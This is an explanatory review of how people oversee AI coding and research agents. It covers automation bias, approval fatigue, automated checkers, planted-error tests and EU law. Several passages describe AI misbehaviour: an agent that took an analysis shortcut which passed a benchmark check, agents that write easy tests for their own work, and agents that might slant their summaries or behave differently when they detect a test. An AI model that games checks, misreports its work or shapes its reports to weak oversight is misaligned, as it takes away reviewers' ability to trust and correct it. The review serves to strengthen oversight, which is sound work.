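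Passi and Singh (2026) draw a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, they say that overseers need knowledge, observation and control before they can intervene effectively. The builders of the agents they studied mostly provided ways to intervene and neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent did.

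### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads to two kinds of error: following wrong advice and missing problems that the system didn't flag.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real tool.

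Other studies report much lower rates, partly because they count differently. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomised trial with eight pathologists, AI assistance made a correct reading wrong in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 per cent. Twelve of those 32 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The AI was wrong only 120 times, so about one in ten of its wrong answers led to such harm. This rate matters more for oversight than the 0.6 per cent, because a reviewer is there to catch the AI's errors.

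People also ignore good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. About 4 per cent of the cadets and 9 per cent of the public followed incorrect advice, and rejecting correct advice was significantly more common in both groups. The experiment didn't test whether people miss problems that the AI fails to mention.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers one explanation for the differences. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four didn't. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, while most of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks. So a reviewer who knows the shop's code probably does better than the most alarming results suggest, though the mammogram readers were experts too.

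### Approval fatigue

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than they submit finished changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer is careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

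Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, including all but six of those the testers caught. Adding the testers' review to the check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

These testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic was arguing for a product with fewer interruptions. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who click without reading probably get through more prompts. But the commands were plainly dangerous, and a real reviewer also has to catch subtly dangerous ones.

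Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users see more incidents and approve more requests. The sample wasn't representative.

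Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't include enough information for them to judge.

### Information the agent didn't write

Evidence from a source other than the agent can help protect a reviewer's judgement. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across flies. Instead it used one fly's speed for the whole group, and by chance that speed was close to the true average. The result passed the benchmark's check, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the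 agent had reached the result.

Raw records are often too long for this. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A well-chosen signal is more practical. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right legs. These should alternate, so a glance at the graph can reveal a faulty analysis. However, labels shifted by a single video frame would still look plausible.

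For the code reviewer, ordinary software could list the files and records a command would alter, and a separate server could run the tests. Passing the tests is weaker evidence if the agent wrote them, because it may have made them easy.

The most direct evidence for this safeguard comes from Anthropic's AI checker, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic included those, the checker became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Even without them, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real examples. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

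An AI's explanations can increase people's over-reliance on it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. So a link to a failing test will probably help a reviewer more than a paragraph about why the failure doesn't matter.

### Judging before seeing the AI's view

An AI's verdict can act as an anchor, pulling a person's own estimate towards it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high score for a defendant's risk of reoffending and then mostly notices facts that fit it. To prevent this, a code reviewer could read the code and write down a provisional verdict before opening the agent's description. Experiments have found that deciding first reduces over-reliance, though people tend to prefer systems that don't require it.

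Having overseers make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice doesn't remove the AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their estimate to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

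The first verdict is still useful because it leaves a record. If a reviewer intended to reject a change but approved it after reading the description, the team can later check which verdict was right.

### Fewer and better-chosen requests

Claude Code users reject only 3 per cent of individual permission requests, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. People may read plans more closely, or plans may give them more to disagree with. Either way, reviewing a plan is a better use of time than reviewing fifty separate commands, if the plan covers the same decisions and the agent keeps to it.

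An automated check can also reduce the number of requests. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent on ordinary actions and a miss rate of 17 per cent on dangerous ones. At those rates, if a team sent every blocked action to the reviewer, about four would be false alarms and 1.7 would be dangerous, on average. The reviewer would see about six requests instead of 1,000, and nearly a third of them would involve dangerous actions. But the reviewer would never see the dangerous actions that the check missed, about one in every 3,000 actions.

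Fixed rules can only partly determine when an AI should ask for approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners found the same permission acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment. For example, deleting files might be acceptable in a scratch folder but not on the live server. The formal models of when an AI should ask can help set the threshold for asking, but the team has to supply the reviewer's real error rate.

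### A second adviser

A team could have another AI review each change and advise the reviewer. This works best if the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose each gives a wrong verdict on 10 changes in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about one change and they disagree on about 18, so the reviewer knows where to look. If they are versions of the same model and share eight of their ten errors, they disagree on only four changes and are both wrong on eight. Because they agree on those eight, the reviewer may be more confident in a bad change than with one adviser.

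The second adviser also influences the reviewer. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for AI second opinions in medicine, warns that a plausible second opinion can push a physician towards the wrong decision. It cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when visual explanations accompanied them. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI advice than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. However, physicians with AI advice did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

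A second adviser should therefore judge the code before it sees the first agent's description. *Trusting the Tool* tests a similar rule on language models that look for security flaws, because they too might defer to another tool's assurances.

### Planted errors and the design of the job

A team can measure a reviewer's vigilance by planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these errors canaries and suggests that a missed one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. Faster approvals alone don't show that vigilance has dropped, since the agent may have improved. But if the reviewer catches fewer planted errors of the same difficulty, the change is in the reviewer.

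A small number of planted errors gives only an imprecise measure of any one reviewer. A reviewer who catches 7 of 10 could have a true detection rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. Teams should therefore combine results across reviewers or over several months. They also need to make the errors realistic and keep them from going live. Reviewers who expect planted errors may look more carefully, which is useful but makes the results less typical of ordinary work. The method is also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could misuse the results to rank staff.

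*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes checking whether the agent's descriptions become more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires. Such a check could reveal an agent adapting to weak oversight, but nobody has tested it yet.

Other safeguards change the reviewer's job. A company can choose a reviewer who gains nothing from approval, stop rewarding the number of approvals, and have reviewers regularly write code without AI so that they stay able to judge code. These measures draw mostly on older research into automation and work psychology, and there is little direct evidence that they help people oversee AI agents.

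### Measuring influence by experiment

Planted errors measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes, but not whether the agent's words caused the reviewer to miss one. To test that, a team can give reviewers the same changes with known flaws and randomly assign each reviewer either the agent's own summary or a neutral one, such as a standard list of altered files and test results.

Suppose each group makes 400 judgements of flawed changes, and reviewers approve 18 per cent with the agent's summary and 10 per cent with the neutral one. The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of

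$$0.08 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{400} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}} \approx 0.08 \pm 0.05$$

or about 3 to 13 points. An effect of zero would be hard to reconcile with this result.

The calculation treats all the judgements as independent. If 40 reviewers in each group make 10 judgements each, a few careless reviewers can affect many judgements. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between judgements by the same reviewer, the interval widens to about 1 to 15 points. Adding reviewers would narrow it more than collecting extra judgements from the same ones.

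The results for sound changes matter too. Suppose 5 changes in 100 are flawed, and the agent's summary also raises approval of sound changes from 80 to 92 per cent. For every 100 changes, reviewers then approve 0.4 more flawed ones and 11.4 more sound ones. The summary has made reviewers more lenient, and whether that leaves the shop worse off depends on how much damage a flaw does.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a related test in medicine, a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that gives physicians a report on a patient. Statistical analysis couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had received PreA's reports from those of physicians who hadn't, which is some evidence that physicians weren't copying the reports wholesale. But a small effect could have gone undetected, and similar notes don't establish that the decisions were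 right. Testing overseers on changes with known flaws solves the second problem, because the right decision is known in advance.

A test that lasts one afternoon also misses slow effects. To find them, a team could keep the two groups separate for several months and then give everyone neutral summaries. If the reviewers who had seen the agent's summaries still approved more flawed changes, the agent's effect on their trust or habits would have outlasted the summaries.

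An agent might also write plainer summaries when it detects a test. The team can avoid this by testing with summaries the agent wrote in past work for changes that were later found to be flawed. But this leaves out changes whose flaws nobody has found, and the agent may have described those most persuasively.

### What EU law requires and forbids

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include tools that sort job applications or score people for credit. A coding agent for an online shop would usually fall outside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people overseeing a system, as appropriate, to interpret and override it, to stop it in a safe state, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with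 exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a warning label could help a provider meet the Act's awareness requirement even if the deployer gives each reviewer 300 requests a day.

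Article 5 bans certain practices for every AI system. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that it applies only when several conditions are met together. The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Since an effect is enough, a company can't defend itself merely by saying that it didn't aim to distort anyone's behaviour. It is still unclear whether the ban would cover an agent that learned from approval ratings to slant its summaries, because its technique might not count as "purposefully" manipulative.

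The ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025, but Article 14 doesn't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Council of the European Union (2026) adopted it on 29 June, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

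### Formality or safeguard

Critics of human oversight argue that laws rely on an ability that people haven't been shown to have. Sterz and colleagues describe it as ironic that companies often introduce AI to avoid human error, then put the same fallible people in charge of catching the AI's errors. Passi and Singh add that a reviewer without enough information or authority becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone better placed to take the blame than to prevent the harm.

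For routine permission prompts, the evidence mostly supports the critics. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers refuse 14 per cent of dangerous ones, they have to answer about 7,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command. An automated check is better at this. Treating human review as effective here may be worse than having no reviewer, because the team may leave out other protections.

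The case for repair is stronger where the reviewer has information that the check lacks. Anthropic's check mostly failed by misjudging whether the user had agreed to an action, which the user can answer directly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* rejects the idea that people will simply adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan is still unfolding. It also doubts that better explanations will be enough, since tired people don't read them.

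A team can test its own reviewers by planting errors in each kind of request and comparing what the reviewers catch with what the automated check catches. If the reviewers add as little as Anthropic's testers did (six catches in 1,053), the team should let the check handle those requests and have the reviewers spend their time on plans, payment code and changes that are hard to undo.
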